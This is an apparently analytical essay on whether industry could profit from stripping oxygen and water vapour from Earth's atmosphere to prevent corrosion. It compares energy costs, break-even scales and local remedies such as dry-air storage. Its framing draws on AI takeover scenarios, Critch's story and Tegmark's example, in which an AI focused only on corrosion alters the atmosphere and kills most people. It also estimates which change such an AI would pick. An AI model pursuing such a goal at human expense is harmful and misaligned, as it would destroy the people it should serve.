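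Cooling towers would work unusually well in dry gas. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries off about 2.4 megajoules of heat, and in perfectly dry gas at 30 °C a wet surface can cool to around 10 °C. But removing one megawatt of heat this way would add about 36 tonnes of water vapor a day to the atmosphere, undoing some of the drying that had been paid for.

The alternative is to blow air past dry radiators, as cars do. With the oxygen gone, the air would be about 23 percent thinner, so fans would have to move about 30 percent more of it to carry away the same heat. The planet would also cool as it lost its water vapor, and the colder surroundings would make up for some of this.

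### Sunlight without an ozone layer

Ozone forms from oxygen, so the ozone layer would disappear too. Ozone and oxygen now absorb nearly all sunlight with a wavelength below about 300 nanometers, whereas nitrogen lets almost all of it through down to 200 and beyond. The energy of such light, per mole of photons, is

$$E = \frac{119{,}600}{\lambda}\ \text{kJ}$$

with the wavelength *λ* in nanometers. At 300 nanometers this is about 400 kilojoules, and at 220 it is 540. Breaking a mole of the carbon-carbon bonds in an ordinary plastic takes about 350 kilojoules, and the tougher carbon-fluorine bonds in Teflon take about 485. Materials that are nearly immune to sunlight today would thus become vulnerable.

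Without oxygen, a broken bond would not set off the chain reaction that makes cable insulation brittle, so plastic in the shade would last much longer than it does now. In direct sunlight, the stronger ultraviolet would still break bonds one at a time, so whether plastic there would last longer than it does now probably depends on the type of plastic.

Equipment is easy to shield from ultraviolet light. Ordinary window glass stops most light below 300 nanometers, and solar panels already have glass on the front. Metal needs no protection, and soot mixed into a cable's outer layer confines the damage to a thin layer at the surface.

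### What engineering could replace

The costs below are for an industry of today's size, and the verdicts are rough.

| Loss | Substitute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free oxygen for fuel, in today's economy | Electricity and new equipment | Very high; $2.1 trillion a year in the example above |
| Free oxygen for fuel, in a solar and nuclear economy | Electric heat and motors | Low |
| Repair of oxide films | Oil, coatings, a trace of oxygen | Low |
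| Moisture for graphite | Treated brushes, brushless motors | Low |
| Oxygen as a raw material | Water or ore | Up to $43 billion a year |
| Rain and rivers | Desalinated seawater, recycling | Up to $360 billion a year, plus pumping |
| Hydropower | Other power stations, batteries | Up to $315 billion a year, plus storage |
| Evaporative cooling | Dry radiators, seawater | Moderate |
| Ozone shield | Glass, metal, pigments | Low |

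These losses could easily exceed the entire saving on corrosion in an economy that burns fuel. In an economy that runs on sunlight and reactors, the priced losses total about $0.7 trillion a year, roughly a third of the $2.0 trillion upper bound on the direct saving. Most of that $0.7 trillion comes from losing the water vapor. If industry removed only the oxygen, it would keep rain and dams, and wet steel would still rust far more slowly than it does now.

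## What would it take to remove oxygen and water vapor from Earth's atmosphere?

Air pressure at the ground is simply the weight of the air above it, so pressure readings reveal how much air there is. Trenberth and Smith, in *The Mass of the Atmosphere*, put the dry air at 5.135 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. Oxygen makes up 20.95 percent of its molecules, and an oxygen molecule is slightly heavier than the average one, so the oxygen weighs

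$$5.135\times10^{18}\times0.2095\times\frac{32.0}{29.0}\approx1.19\times10^{18}\ \text{kg}$$

or 1.19 million billion tonnes. The water vapor weighs about 1.27 × 10¹⁶ kilograms, roughly a ninetieth as much. An average square meter of Earth has 2,330 kilograms of oxygen above it, but only 25 kilograms of vapor.

The atmosphere holds a huge amount of oxygen, and that amount changes very slowly, so removing it would be an enormous job, but one that might eventually be finished. There is far less water vapor to remove, but evaporation from the sea keeps replacing it, so the work would never end unless something stopped that evaporation.

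For comparison, the world's energy supply is about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, according to the Energy Institute. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter, averaged over day and night. That comes to 3.9 × 10²⁴ joules a year, over 6,000 times the world's energy supply.

### Distilling the whole atmosphere

Air distillation plants typically use over 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne of oxygen, as Variny, Jediná and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Oxygen Production-Related Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Improved Compression Heat Management*, report. *Exergy Analysis of Coal-Based Series Polygeneration Systems for Methanol and Electricity Co-Production* gives 220 to 270 for large plants. At 200, the whole atmosphere's oxygen would take

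$$1.19\times10^{15}\ \text{t}\times200\ \tfrac{\text{kWh}}{\text{t}}\times3.6\times10^{6}\ \tfrac{\text{J}}{\text{kWh}}\approx8.6\times10^{23}\ \text{J}$$

That is about 1,400 years of the world's present energy supply, but less than three months of the sunlight Earth absorbs. To finish in a century, industry would need 270 trillion watts of electricity. Solar panels that average 40 watts per square meter could supply it from 6.8 million square kilometers, an area slightly smaller than Australia.

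Separating purer oxygen from air takes more energy. *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* (2021), a plan for a rocket whose spaceport would make its own oxygen, lists 200 kilowatt-hours per tonne for gas that is 95 percent oxygen and 320 to 390 for gas that is 99.5 percent oxygen. Anyone who only wants to remove the oxygen could settle for 95 percent, since the rest is mostly argon.

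The estimate of 8.6 × 10²³ joules is still too low, because the last traces cost more to remove. The theoretical minimum rises only slowly. Banaszkiewicz and Chorowski (2018), in *Energy Consumption of Air-Separation Adsorption Methods*, give the least work that can separate a mixture of gases as

$$W=\sum_i n_iRT\ln\frac{1}{y_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of moles of gas *i*, $y_i$ its share of the molecules, *R* the gas constant and *T* the temperature. For oxygen in ordinary air, this comes to about 51 kilowatt-hours a tonne. Taking a little oxygen out of a large amount of air requires at least $RT\ln(1/y)$ per mole. That is about 33 kilowatt-hours a tonne at today's concentration and 170 once 99.9 percent of the oxygen has gone, a fivefold increase.

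Real plants are much further from this ideal when oxygen is scarce. Variny and colleagues explain that most of a plant's energy goes into compressing air to five to seven times atmospheric pressure, and the plant has to compress the nitrogen along with the oxygen. Once 99.9 percent of the oxygen is gone, each remaining tonne is mixed with 1,000 times as much other gas as a tonne of oxygen is today.

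The plants would also return their nitrogen to the same sky they draw from, so they would process much of the air again and again. Suppose the winds keep the air well mixed and each plant removes all the oxygen from the air it takes in. To reduce the oxygen from $O_0$ to *O*, the plants must then process a mass of air

$$A=N\ln\frac{O_0}{O}+(O_0-O)$$

where *N* is the mass of everything in dry air except oxygen. If each tonne of air always takes 46 kilowatt-hours, as it does at 200 kilowatt-hours per tonne of oxygen today, the totals are as follows.

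| Oxygen removed | Air processed, in atmospheres | Energy (J) | Years of world energy supply | Years of absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 5.6 × 10²³ | 900 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 3.8 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 5,400 | 0.84 |
| 99.9% | 5.5 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 7,900 | 1.2 |

Halving the oxygen would do little to protect wet steel from rust. By the earlier estimate for a water film 100 µm thick, constantly wet steel could still rust by up to 20 µm a year in air with 1 percent of today's oxygen. Removing 99 percent of the oxygen is therefore about the least worth considering to limit rust. Doing so within a century would require solar panels covering about a sixth of Earth's land.

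### Somewhere to put it

As a liquid, the oxygen would fill about a million cubic kilometers, enough to cover the planet 2 meters deep. It boils at −183 °C. Based on the spaceport plan's figures, separating and liquefying a tonne takes 915 kilowatt-hours. Doing this for all the oxygen would take 3.9 × 10²⁴ joules, about as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight in a year, not counting the repeated passes.

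The owner would then have to keep the liquid oxygen cold. Large tanks for liquefied natural gas hold around 200,000 cubic meters, and about 0.05 percent of their contents boils off each day. Five billion such tanks could hold the oxygen. If it boiled off at the same rate, about 600 billion tonnes would evaporate every day, and liquefying that again at 525 kilowatt-hours a tonne would take roughly a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Bigger tanks with better insulation would greatly reduce the boil-off, since a larger tank has less surface for its volume. But the store would need cooling for as long as anyone wanted the air to stay free of oxygen. If 1 percent of the original oxygen were still in the air, a leak of 1 percent of the store would double that amount.

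Living things would also put oxygen back. Photosynthesis releases about 9 × 10¹⁵ moles of oxygen a year, or 290 billion tonnes (Ozaki and Reinhard, 2021, *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*). Animals and microbes now use up almost all of it. Algae in the sea release a little over two-fifths of the total, so if they outlived the animals and microbes, they could restore 1 percent of the oxygen now in the atmosphere in about a century. Anyone who removed the oxygen would have to kill most of the plants and algae or keep removing oxygen.

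Throwing the oxygen into space would avoid the storage problem. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 62.5 megajoules, nearly 90 times the energy needed to separate it from air. Removing all the oxygen this way would take 7.4 × 10²⁵ joules with perfectly efficient equipment, as much energy as the sunlight Earth absorbs in 19 years. This is a useful upper bound on the energy needed for disposal, because nobody would choose a method that took more.

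Carrying the gas away by rocket would not be practical. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes, the job would take 12 trillion flights, or 1.1 billion years at Musk's target of 30 launches a day. The rockets would also burn oxygen, and much of the gas they left in low orbit would drift back down. Heating the upper atmosphere until gas escaped would be worse, because nitrogen molecules are lighter than oxygen molecules and would tend to escape first.

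### Burning it away

The oxygen would not need to be stored in tanks if it reacted with something that held it permanently. The obvious candidate is carbon. Burning 12 grams of carbon consumes 32 grams of oxygen, so consuming all the atmosphere's oxygen would take about 450,000 billion tonnes of carbon.

The world has far too little fuel to remove the oxygen by burning it. The geochemist Wallace Broecker made this point in 1970 in response to fears that pollution would suffocate everyone. In his later essay *Et tu, O2?*, he writes that burning all the fossil fuels, trees and organic matter in soils would use only a few percent of the oxygen. Estimates from around 1970 put recoverable coal, oil and gas, including shale oil, at a little over 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Broecker notes that fossil fuels use about 1.4 molecules of oxygen for each atom of carbon, because they also contain hydrogen.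 Burning those reserves would therefore use about 1 percent of the oxygen. Burning living matter and the organic matter in soils would use roughly another 1 percent, and more generous estimates of the world's coal raise the total somewhat.

Newer work supports Broecker's basic point. The Scripps O2 Program, on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, calls it still valid and estimates that burning fuel had used about 0.1 percent of the oxygen by 2005. In *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021) expect the loss to continue for centuries but to stay very small even in extreme scenarios, because the amount of fuel limits it.

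*The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* (Martin and colleagues, 2017) cites the one contrary projection, a model in which the oxygen runs out within several thousand years. As Keeling and colleagues point out, that model is a parabola, which keeps curving downward whether or not any fuel is left. For the oxygen to run out as projected, people would have to burn around a hundred times the carbon in those recoverable reserves.

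Ordinary sedimentary rock holds much more carbon, the remains of organisms buried in mud over hundreds of millions of years. Textbook estimates put it at about 15 million billion tonnes, so burning 3 percent of it would be enough to use up the oxygen. But this carbon is dilute. A typical shale might contain 1 percent carbon. Burning the carbon in a kilogram of such rock releases about 0.33 megajoules, while heating the kilogram to 500 °C takes about half a megajoule, so the rock would not keep burning without some way to recycle the heat.

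Burning carbon would also replace each oxygen molecule with a carbon dioxide molecule. Until the sea absorbed some of it, carbon dioxide would make up about 21 percent of the air, nearly 500 times today's share. That is nine doublings, and at 3 °C per doubling the planet would warm by 27 °C, though that rule is unreliable so far outside the range it was made for. Air holds roughly 7 percent more water vapor for each degree of warming, so removing the oxygen this way would make the air several times as moist.

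Rain would have a pH of about 4.3, nearly twenty times as acidic as clean rain today. Carbonic acid corrodes steel even without oxygen, as it does in oil pipelines. By a standard rule of thumb for pipelines, bare steel under flowing water at this pressure of carbon dioxide would lose up to about 400 µm a year, more than it loses in the air of almost any town. Steel under a thin film of rainwater would probably lose much less, because dissolved iron soon builds up in the film. Even so, burning this much carbon might prevent less corrosion than hoped.

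### Rusting it away

Rock can take up oxygen without releasing carbon dioxide. Earth's interior contains so much unoxidized material that, as Broecker puts it, the oxygen would be "totally annihilated" if someone stirred the atmosphere, ocean and soils back into it. The most accessible such rock is basalt, the dark lava under most of the seafloor. Roughly a tenth of its weight is iron oxide that can take up more oxygen:

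$$\mathrm{4FeO+O_2\rightarrow2Fe_2O_3}$$

A tonne of oxygen needs 9 tonnes of this oxide, and therefore 90 tonnes of basalt.

| Reactant | Needed per tonne of oxygen | Total needed (tonnes) | Heat released, in years of absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 0.38 t | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 |
| Shale with 1% carbon | 38 t | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ | 3.8 |
| Basalt with 10% iron oxide | 90 t | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | about 5 |
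| Metallic iron | 2.3 t | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 5.3 |

The basalt would cover all the land in a layer 240 meters thick. Digging it up would take a million years at the rate the world now extracts rock, ore, fuel, sand and crops, which is about 100 billion tonnes a year.

The lava would also have to be ground up, because oxygen barely penetrates solid lava. If fine grinding takes 30 kilowatt-hours a tonne, grinding all of it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ joules, more than three times what the distillation plants would use to remove 99 percent of the oxygen. However, the wind would bring air to the rock without any added energy, and the oxygen would stay in the rock without cooling.

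The heat would matter only if the removal were fast. If released over a century, the heat from basalt would add more than ten watts per square meter to the 240 that Earth absorbs from the Sun, enough to warm the planet by several degrees. Over a thousand years, it would add a little over one watt per square meter.

### Why a metal industry does not use up oxygen

An economy full of machines would not use up the atmosphere's oxygen through rust if it smelted its iron with electricity. Iron ore is already oxidized, so a smelter must remove as much oxygen from it as the iron will take up again when it corrodes. An electric smelter releases that oxygen as gas, so a full cycle from ore to metal to rust leaves the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere unchanged.

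Smelting with carbon gives a different result:

$$\mathrm{2Fe_2O_3+3C\rightarrow4Fe+3CO_2}$$

Smelting iron ore with coke removes the ore's oxygen as carbon dioxide, and the iron takes oxygen from the air when it later rusts. The net effect of the two steps is that carbon and oxygen become carbon dioxide. A steel industry of this kind therefore lowers atmospheric oxygen only as much as burning its coke would, so the fuel supply limits this method too.

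Rusting steel would remove little of the atmosphere's oxygen. The world has made very roughly 70 billion tonnes of steel since the industry began. If all of it rusted completely, it would take up about 30 billion tonnes of oxygen, less than the world's fires and engines use in a year.

Copper, zinc and nickel are partial exceptions, because they come largely from ores that contain sulfur instead of oxygen, and smelting these ores consumes oxygen. Making a tonne of copper from its most common ore uses about 1.3 tonnes of oxygen. The world mines only some 23 million tonnes of copper a year, so at that rate copper smelting would take about 40 million years to use up the atmosphere's oxygen.

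A large machine industry would more likely add oxygen to the air than remove it. Solar panels and processors need silicon, which comes from sand, and sand is more than half oxygen by weight. Aluminum ore also contains oxygen. Refining 10 trillion tonnes of silicon and aluminum with electricity alone would raise the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere by nearly 1 percent. To keep the air free of oxygen, industry would have to capture the oxygen released by its own smelters.

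### How long oxygen would last by neglect

In Critch's story, the oxygen dwindles through neglect. How fast that could happen depends on what would consume the oxygen if nothing replaced it.

If all plants died, the animals, fungi and bacteria that eat them would finish the remaining food and starve after using about 1 percent of the oxygen in the air. These organisms use nearly all of the oxygen that plants make, so the time plants take to make an atmosphere's worth doesn't measure how long the oxygen would last without them. That time is about 4,100 years, found by dividing the 3.7 × 10¹⁹ moles of oxygen in the air by the yearly output that Ozaki and Reinhard give for photosynthesis. Broecker puts it at about 2,000 years, perhaps because his figure includes the oxygen that plants use themselves.

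Broecker compares Earth with Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona where eight people lived in the early 1990s. The builders had put so much organic matter in its soil that bacteria used about 30 percent more oxygen each day than the plants produced. After 16 months the oxygen had fallen from 21 to 14 percent, equivalent to the air at 17,000 feet (about 5,200 meters), and trucks had to bring in more. The plants produced as much oxygen each year as the Biosphere 2 atmosphere held, so any imbalance showed up quickly. Earth has about 2,000 times as much oxygen relative to its plant life, and its oxygen production and use are far closer to balance.

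After the food ran out, only slow geological processes would remain. Old carbon and iron sulfide oxidize where erosion exposes them, and volcanoes release gases that react with oxygen. Textbook estimates put these losses at 10 to 20 trillion moles a year, so the supply would last

$$\frac{3.7\times10^{19}}{(1\ \text{to}\ 2)\times10^{13}}\approx2\ \text{to}\ 4\ \text{million years}$$

and somewhat longer in practice, since the reactions slow down as oxygen becomes scarce. Falling to the level in Biosphere 2 would take from several hundred thousand to over a million years. People in a world without plants would starve long before they had trouble breathing.

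Killing only the land plants might not lower oxygen very much. Ozaki and Reinhard ran a model of Earth's chemistry and climate about 400,000 times with different assumptions, kept the 4,787 runs that roughly matched today's planet, and continued them into the future. On average, oxygen stayed above 1 percent of its present level for another 1.08 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.14 billion. It eventually falls because the slowly brightening Sun warms the planet and reduces carbon dioxide until plants starve. With no land plants in the model, oxygen levels were somewhat lower but stayed above the 1 percent threshold for nearly as long, 1.04 billion years. Covering every continent with solar panels, but not the sea, would therefore probably leave oxygen in the atmosphere.

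Neglect could remove the oxygen faster if industry kept growing and left crushed basalt exposed to the air. An industry that began by digging up 100 billion tonnes of basalt a year and grew by 3 percent a year would have dug up enough to absorb all the oxygen after about 350 years. But the same industry would presumably be digging for metal and silicon, and almost half the weight of basalt is oxygen. Refining even a few percent of the rock with electricity would release more oxygen than the rest could absorb. Critch's ending would therefore require the companies to dig up a great deal of rock and refine very little of it.

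### The sea replaces the vapor in nine days

A water molecule spends an average of 8.9 days in the air before it falls as rain or snow, as van der Ent and Tuinenburg (2017) calculate in *The residence time of water in the atmosphere revisited* from the amount of vapor and the rates of rain and evaporation. They reject an estimate of 4 to 5 days, which came from a method that can greatly overestimate evaporation. The energy required is a good reason to prefer their figure, since replacing all the vapor in the atmosphere every nine days already takes a third of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and replacing it in half the time would take two thirds.

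Ordinary refrigerating dehumidifiers remove 2 kilograms of water per kilowatt-hour, so drying the air once would take 2.3 × 10²² joules, or 38 years of the world's energy supply. But most of the vapor would be back nine days later. To keep the air dry, the dehumidifiers would have to remove 1.4 trillion tonnes of water a day for as long as there was an open sea. That would take about 30,000 trillion watts, roughly a quarter of all the sunlight Earth absorbs, and probably even more, because water evaporates faster into dry air.

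So the owner has to stop the evaporation itself, and one way is to cover the sea. Reservoir managers have tried films of fatty alcohol one molecule thick, which reduce evaporation by perhaps a quarter in good conditions. About 700,000 tonnes would coat every ocean once, but wind and waves break up the film within days. A plastic sheet a tenth of a millimeter thick would work better until the first big storm tore it, but covering 361 million square kilometers would take 33 billion tonnes of plastic, or about 75 years of the world's present output.

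Covered water would also get warmer, because evaporation is the main way the sea loses the heat it gets from the Sun. But drier air would let more heat escape to space, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger. Lakes, wet soil and plants, which supply around a seventh of the vapor, would need covering too. An industry that filled the oceans with floating solar panels to generate electricity would dry the air somewhat as a side effect.

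### Freezing the sea

The other way to remove water vapor is to make the planet so cold that little water evaporates. The amount of vapor that air can hold falls by about half for every 10 °C of cooling.

Water vapor and clouds provide about three-quarters of the greenhouse effect, which keeps Earth's surface roughly 33 °C warmer than it would otherwise be. Carbon dioxide provides about a fifth, and methane, ozone and other minor contributors provide the rest. But vapor condenses when the air cools and carbon dioxide doesn't, so vapor stays in the air only because the other gases keep the air warm enough. Without those gases, the air would cool and some vapor would fall as rain and snow. With less vapor, the air would cool further, and ice would spread and reflect more sunlight.

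When climate modelers removed all the greenhouse gases that do not condense from a simulated atmosphere, the average surface temperature fell by 4.6 °C in the first year. After fifty years it was −21 °C, and a tenth of the water vapor remained. Sea ice had spread from 5 percent of the globe to 47 percent, but a third of the ocean, mostly in the tropics, was still free of ice and evaporating.

Carbon dioxide is much easier to remove than oxygen because there is so little of it. The air contains about 3.3 trillion tonnes, a few hundredths of a percent of its molecules. Machines that capture it from air now use about 2,000 kilowatt-hours a tonne. At that rate, removing all of it would take 2.4 × 10²² joules, or 40 years of the world's energy supply. The sea contains some fifty times as much carbon as the air and would release part of it as the concentration in the air fell, so the total might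 be several times higher. Even then, it would be far less than the 5,400 years of energy supply needed to distill out 99 percent of the oxygen. Industry could also cool the planet by blocking sunlight, but the particles usually proposed for this are sulfates, which would come down as acid.

Crushed basalt also absorbs carbon dioxide, because its calcium and magnesium bind the gas as solid carbonate. A tonne of basalt can hold roughly 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Less than 1 percent of the basalt needed to use up the oxygen would therefore absorb all the carbon dioxide in the air and sea. The planet would freeze before most of the basalt had rusted.

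If the planet were frozen, the relative humidity of the outdoor air, which is the measure of dryness that matters most for corrosion, would stay high, especially over ice. Steel outdoors would still last longer, as it does in Siberia, because water on it would be frozen most of the time. Air that is saturated at −21 °C has a relative humidity of only 4 percent after it warms to 20 °C, so the air inside any heated building, or around any machine that warmed itself, would be very dry at no extra cost.

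Solar panels would generate less power than under a completely dry sky. In the simulation, cloud cover rose from 58 percent to more than 75 percent even as the water vapor disappeared, and the share of sunlight the planet reflected rose from 29 to 42 percent. Machines near the tropics would still be exposed to open sea and salt spray.

Once the ice had spread, maintaining it would take comparatively little effort. It would mean capturing the carbon dioxide that volcanoes release, which is a few hundred million tonnes a year. If the figure is 400 million, capturing it at the same energy per tonne would use 800 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about 2.5 percent of current world generation. An industry that still burned fuel would also have to capture its own carbon dioxide, which at today's rate would be about ninety times the volcanic amount.

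## Could changing the whole atmosphere ever cost less than sealing machines or moving them?

At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to separate out all of the atmosphere's oxygen would cost about $12,000 trillion. Corrosion costs the world about $2.5 trillion a year. Even if removing the oxygen ended all corrosion, the savings would take about 4,800 years to cover the electricity. At 3 percent interest, they would never cover it, because the interest alone would be about $360 trillion a year, more than three times the world's annual economic output.

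Removing oxygen and water vapor from the whole atmosphere would therefore cost too much for an industry of today's size, but a much larger industry could spread the cost over more machines.

### How large industry would have to be

Let *F* be the cost of changing the atmosphere, which the owner pays evenly over the *T* years the work takes, and let *U* be the yearly cost of keeping it changed. *N* is the amount of exposed machinery, where 1 unit is all the machinery that today's industry has in the open air. For each unit, *s* is the yearly cost of the cheapest local protection, minus what the machinery loses by doing without the gases. The interest rate is *r*.

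Assume that the owner gains nothing until the work is finished and then gains $sN-U$ every year. In present value, the cost and the gain are

$$\frac{F}{T}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-rT}}{r}\qquad\text{and}\qquad(sN-U)\,\frac{e^{-rT}}{r}$$

They are equal at the break-even scale:

$$N^*=\frac{1}{s}\left(U+F\,\frac{e^{rT}-1}{T}\right)$$

If the work took no time, the last fraction would equal *r*, and the owner would have to cover only the interest on *F*. At 3 percent interest and 100 years of work, the fraction is 0.19, over six times *r*, because money spent in the early decades earns nothing for most of a century.

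Protecting wet steel would mean removing about 99 percent of the oxygen. The electricity for this, including repeated passes through the separation plants, would cost about $44 quadrillion at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The runs below use that figure for *F*. They leave out the cost of the plants, oxygen storage and all upkeep, which makes removal look cheaper than it would be.

The value of *s* is harder to choose. Ending atmospheric corrosion today would save at most $2.0 trillion a year in direct costs, on a generous estimate, but the relevant figure is the cost of preventing that damage locally. The US military's experience gives some indication of that cost. GAO's *Defense Management* (2006), a report by the agency that audits spending for Congress, says that equipment American forces took out of storage for the Iraq war in 2003 was in good condition. Most of it had been kept in humidity-controlled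 buildings. An Army study found that such shelter returned at least $8 for every $1 invested.

At that ratio, preventing $2.0 trillion of damage would cost $0.25 trillion. Stored vehicles are easier to shelter than working cranes and bridges, so the actual cost could be several times higher.

| Size of industry (today = 1) | Electricity per kWh | Yearly saving that removal needs | Saving, counting the whole atmospheric bill | Saving, counting the cheapest local remedy |
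|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cents | $8,500 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $0.25 trillion |
| 100 | 1 cent | $1,700 trillion | $200 trillion | $25 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1 cent | $1,700 trillion | $2,000 trillion | $250 trillion |
| 1,000 | 0.1 cent | $170 trillion | $2,000 trillion | $250 trillion |

For an industry 1,000 times the size of today's, with electricity at 1 cent, removal looks profitable if we count the full cost of atmospheric corrosion as savings. The break-even size is then about 850 times today's industry. If we count only what the cheapest local remedy would cost, removal saves less than a sixth of what it needs to break even, and the break-even size rises to about 6,800 times today's industry.

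With electricity at a tenth of a cent, removal passes both tests, though it only narrowly beats local protection. If abundant energy and robots also made local protection a third cheaper, removal would fail again. It would also fail if the owner had to store the oxygen. Grinding enough basalt to absorb it would take nearly four times as much electricity as separating it, which would raise the required saving to about $640 trillion a year.

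### Interest and waiting

Apart from the choice of *s*, the interest rate affects the break-even scale most. Raising the rate from 1 to 5 percent increases that scale 86-fold if the work takes a century. At 1 percent and 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, removal would break even with local protection if industry were about 600 times its present scale.

An automated economy could easily have a much higher rate. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast industry could grow if robots and AI did all the work. It starts from the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from each other, and assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Output then doubles about once a year, or closer to once every two years if industry runs on electricity instead of fossil fuels.

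If capital doubles every year, a benefit that arrives in ten years is worth about a thousandth of the same benefit today. But there would also be about a thousand times more machinery to benefit by then, so discounting alone doesn't show that removing the oxygen and water vapor should wait. However, an owner who spends a year building more machines first will have twice the capacity to do the removal, so waiting is nearly always better while growth lasts.

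*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that machines copying themselves across a planet's surface can keep doubling for only a few generations. After that, only the machines at the edge of the colony have free ground next to them, so the total number of machines grows roughly with the square of time. As growth slows, interest rates might fall far enough for a century-long project to make sense, unless there are better investments elsewhere, such as in space.

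There is also a limit to how large the industry can become. An industry 1,000 times larger than today's, using as much energy per unit of machinery, would need solar panels averaging 40 watts per square meter on nearly nine-tenths of the planet, including most of the sea. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a higher ceiling for solar power on Earth, about 3,000 times today's energy capture. If "today's energy capture" means today's total energy supply, reaching that ceiling would require panels that convert over half of all the sunlight reaching the surface. The break-even scale of 6,800 times today's industry exceeds even that ceiling.

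### Freezing the planet would be much cheaper

An owner could get rid of most water vapor by removing the carbon dioxide from the air and letting the planet freeze. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, capturing the carbon dioxide now in the air would cost about $330 trillion. The sea would release more, so suppose the total is $1 quadrillion and the work and cooling take 50 years. In the same model, at 3 percent interest, freezing the planet would have to save $70 trillion a year to break even, less than a hundredth of what removing the oxygen would have to save.

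Losing rain, rivers and dams would cost today's industry up to about $0.7 trillion a year, which leaves $1.3 trillion of the $2.0 trillion saving. Counting the full cost of changing the atmosphere, industry would then break even at only about 50 times its present size, which is well within reach if it grows.

Freezing the planet would cost more than local protection at any scale if those losses are anywhere near $0.7 trillion, because they exceed the $0.25 trillion saving and grow along with the industry. An industry that recycled its water and had no dams might avoid most of the losses. If it avoided all of them, freezing would break even at about 280 times the scale of today's industry, or about 56 times with electricity at 1 cent. Colder air would also make it cheaper to cool computers.

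This still assumes, wrongly, that freezing the planet would end all atmospheric corrosion. A solar-powered industry would probably concentrate its machines in the tropics, where sunlight is strongest but much of the sea would stay unfrozen.

Even so, the cheapest way to protect machines by changing the whole atmosphere is to make the planet cold and leave the oxygen in place. Either change would kill most people, but an AI that cared only about corrosion and had to choose between them would have little reason to remove the oxygen, as in Tegmark's example.

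### Thicker steel, drier places, better boxes

A simple local remedy for corrosion of outdoor steel is to make the steel thicker. In a typical town, corrosion removes roughly 0.4 to 0.8 millimeters from an exposed surface over 50 years. An extra millimeter on that side, enough to cover that loss, takes about 8 kilograms of steel per square meter, which costs about $5.50 at $700 a tonne. Paint, zinc or a more resistant alloy may be better where the air is salty or weight matters.

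This lets us compare the options without assuming an energy price. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, from Binder's series on automated growth, puts the energy needed to make carbon steel at 13 megajoules per kilogram, so the extra millimeter takes about 100 megajoules per square meter. Removing 99 percent of the oxygen takes about 6,300 megajoules per square meter of Earth's surface. To break even over one 50-year life of the steel, industry would need over 60 square meters of exposed steel for every square meter of Earth's surface, oceans included. Over 1,000 years, it would need about 3 square meters.

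Moving machines to a drier place is cheaper still, if the place suits them in other ways. According to the same article, a very large container ship uses 0.04 megajoules per tonne-kilometer. Shipping a tonne of machinery 10,000 kilometers takes 400 megajoules, or about $6 of electricity. The owner may also have to ship materials in and products out for years, which can cost much more. But many deserts are both dry and sunny, so an industry that runs on solar power would often build there anyway.

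A growing industry would eventually run out of desert. At 100 times today's size, it would need about 45 million square kilometers of solar panels, roughly the area of all the world's deserts, including Antarctica, which is dark for months at a time.

A sealed enclosure works almost anywhere, and owners don't always have to build one. Marine Corps Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Marines, aims to keep the relative humidity around stored vehicles below 50 percent. It blows dried air into tents, metal sheds, existing buildings or the vehicle's own hull, which in a tank is already fairly airtight.

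GAO's *Army National Guard* (1997) studied eight Guard units with equipment that was expensive to maintain, such as tanks, howitzers and armored personnel carriers. It concluded that the Guard could save over $10 million a year by keeping a quarter of this equipment in controlled humidity.

The National Guard spent $75 million on 355 dry-air sites in the mid-1990s, according to *Modernization and Sustainment of the Army National Guard Controlled Humidity Preservation Sites*, a resolution by EANGUS, an association of Guard members. In 1997 an Army center estimated that a fully funded program would yield $1.8 billion in savings and extra productivity over ten years. That is 24 times what the Guard spent, but a fully funded program would have cost more. The association now wants to restart the program, so the large estimated savings were evidently not enough to keep it going.

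The next table compares the yearly cost of different ways to protect $100 million of machinery. For moving machinery to orbit, I assume the machinery is AI servers that cost $30 million per megawatt, and I count only the cost of launching their power supply. For changing the atmosphere, I assume that today's industry has $100 trillion of exposed machinery.

| Remedy | Cost per year | When protection starts |
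|---|---|---|
| Dry air in an existing hall | $27,000 | Within days |
| Gas-tight hall filled with nitrogen | $700,000 | About 40 days after construction |
| Orbit, at $200 per kilogram | $2.7 million | After launch |
| Orbit, at $3,600 per kilogram | $49 million | After launch |
| Removing oxygen, with industry 1,000 times larger and electricity at 1 cent | $1.7 million | After about a century |
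| Removing oxygen today | $8.5 billion | After about a century |

Coatings, extra steel and dry sites are hard to fit into the table because their cost depends heavily on the machine. They are usually the first choice for structures that have to stand outdoors. Dry air is the first choice for most machines that can work under a roof, and nitrogen is for the few that need it. Protection from air is a poor reason to move machines off Earth, but machines put there for the sunlight get that protection at no extra cost.

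Even if machine industry were 1,000 times its present size, removing oxygen from the atmosphere would cost over twice as much as putting every machine in a nitrogen-filled hall, and about 60 times as much as drying the halls. It would also leave the machines in humid air.

### Half a job

An owner can seal one machine today and benefit immediately. It makes sense to seal the machines that corrode fastest first, then the next worst, and to stop when another seal would cost more than it saves. If the seals turn out to be unnecessary, the owner has wasted money on only a few. Even an imperfect seal helps, since partial drying is often enough.

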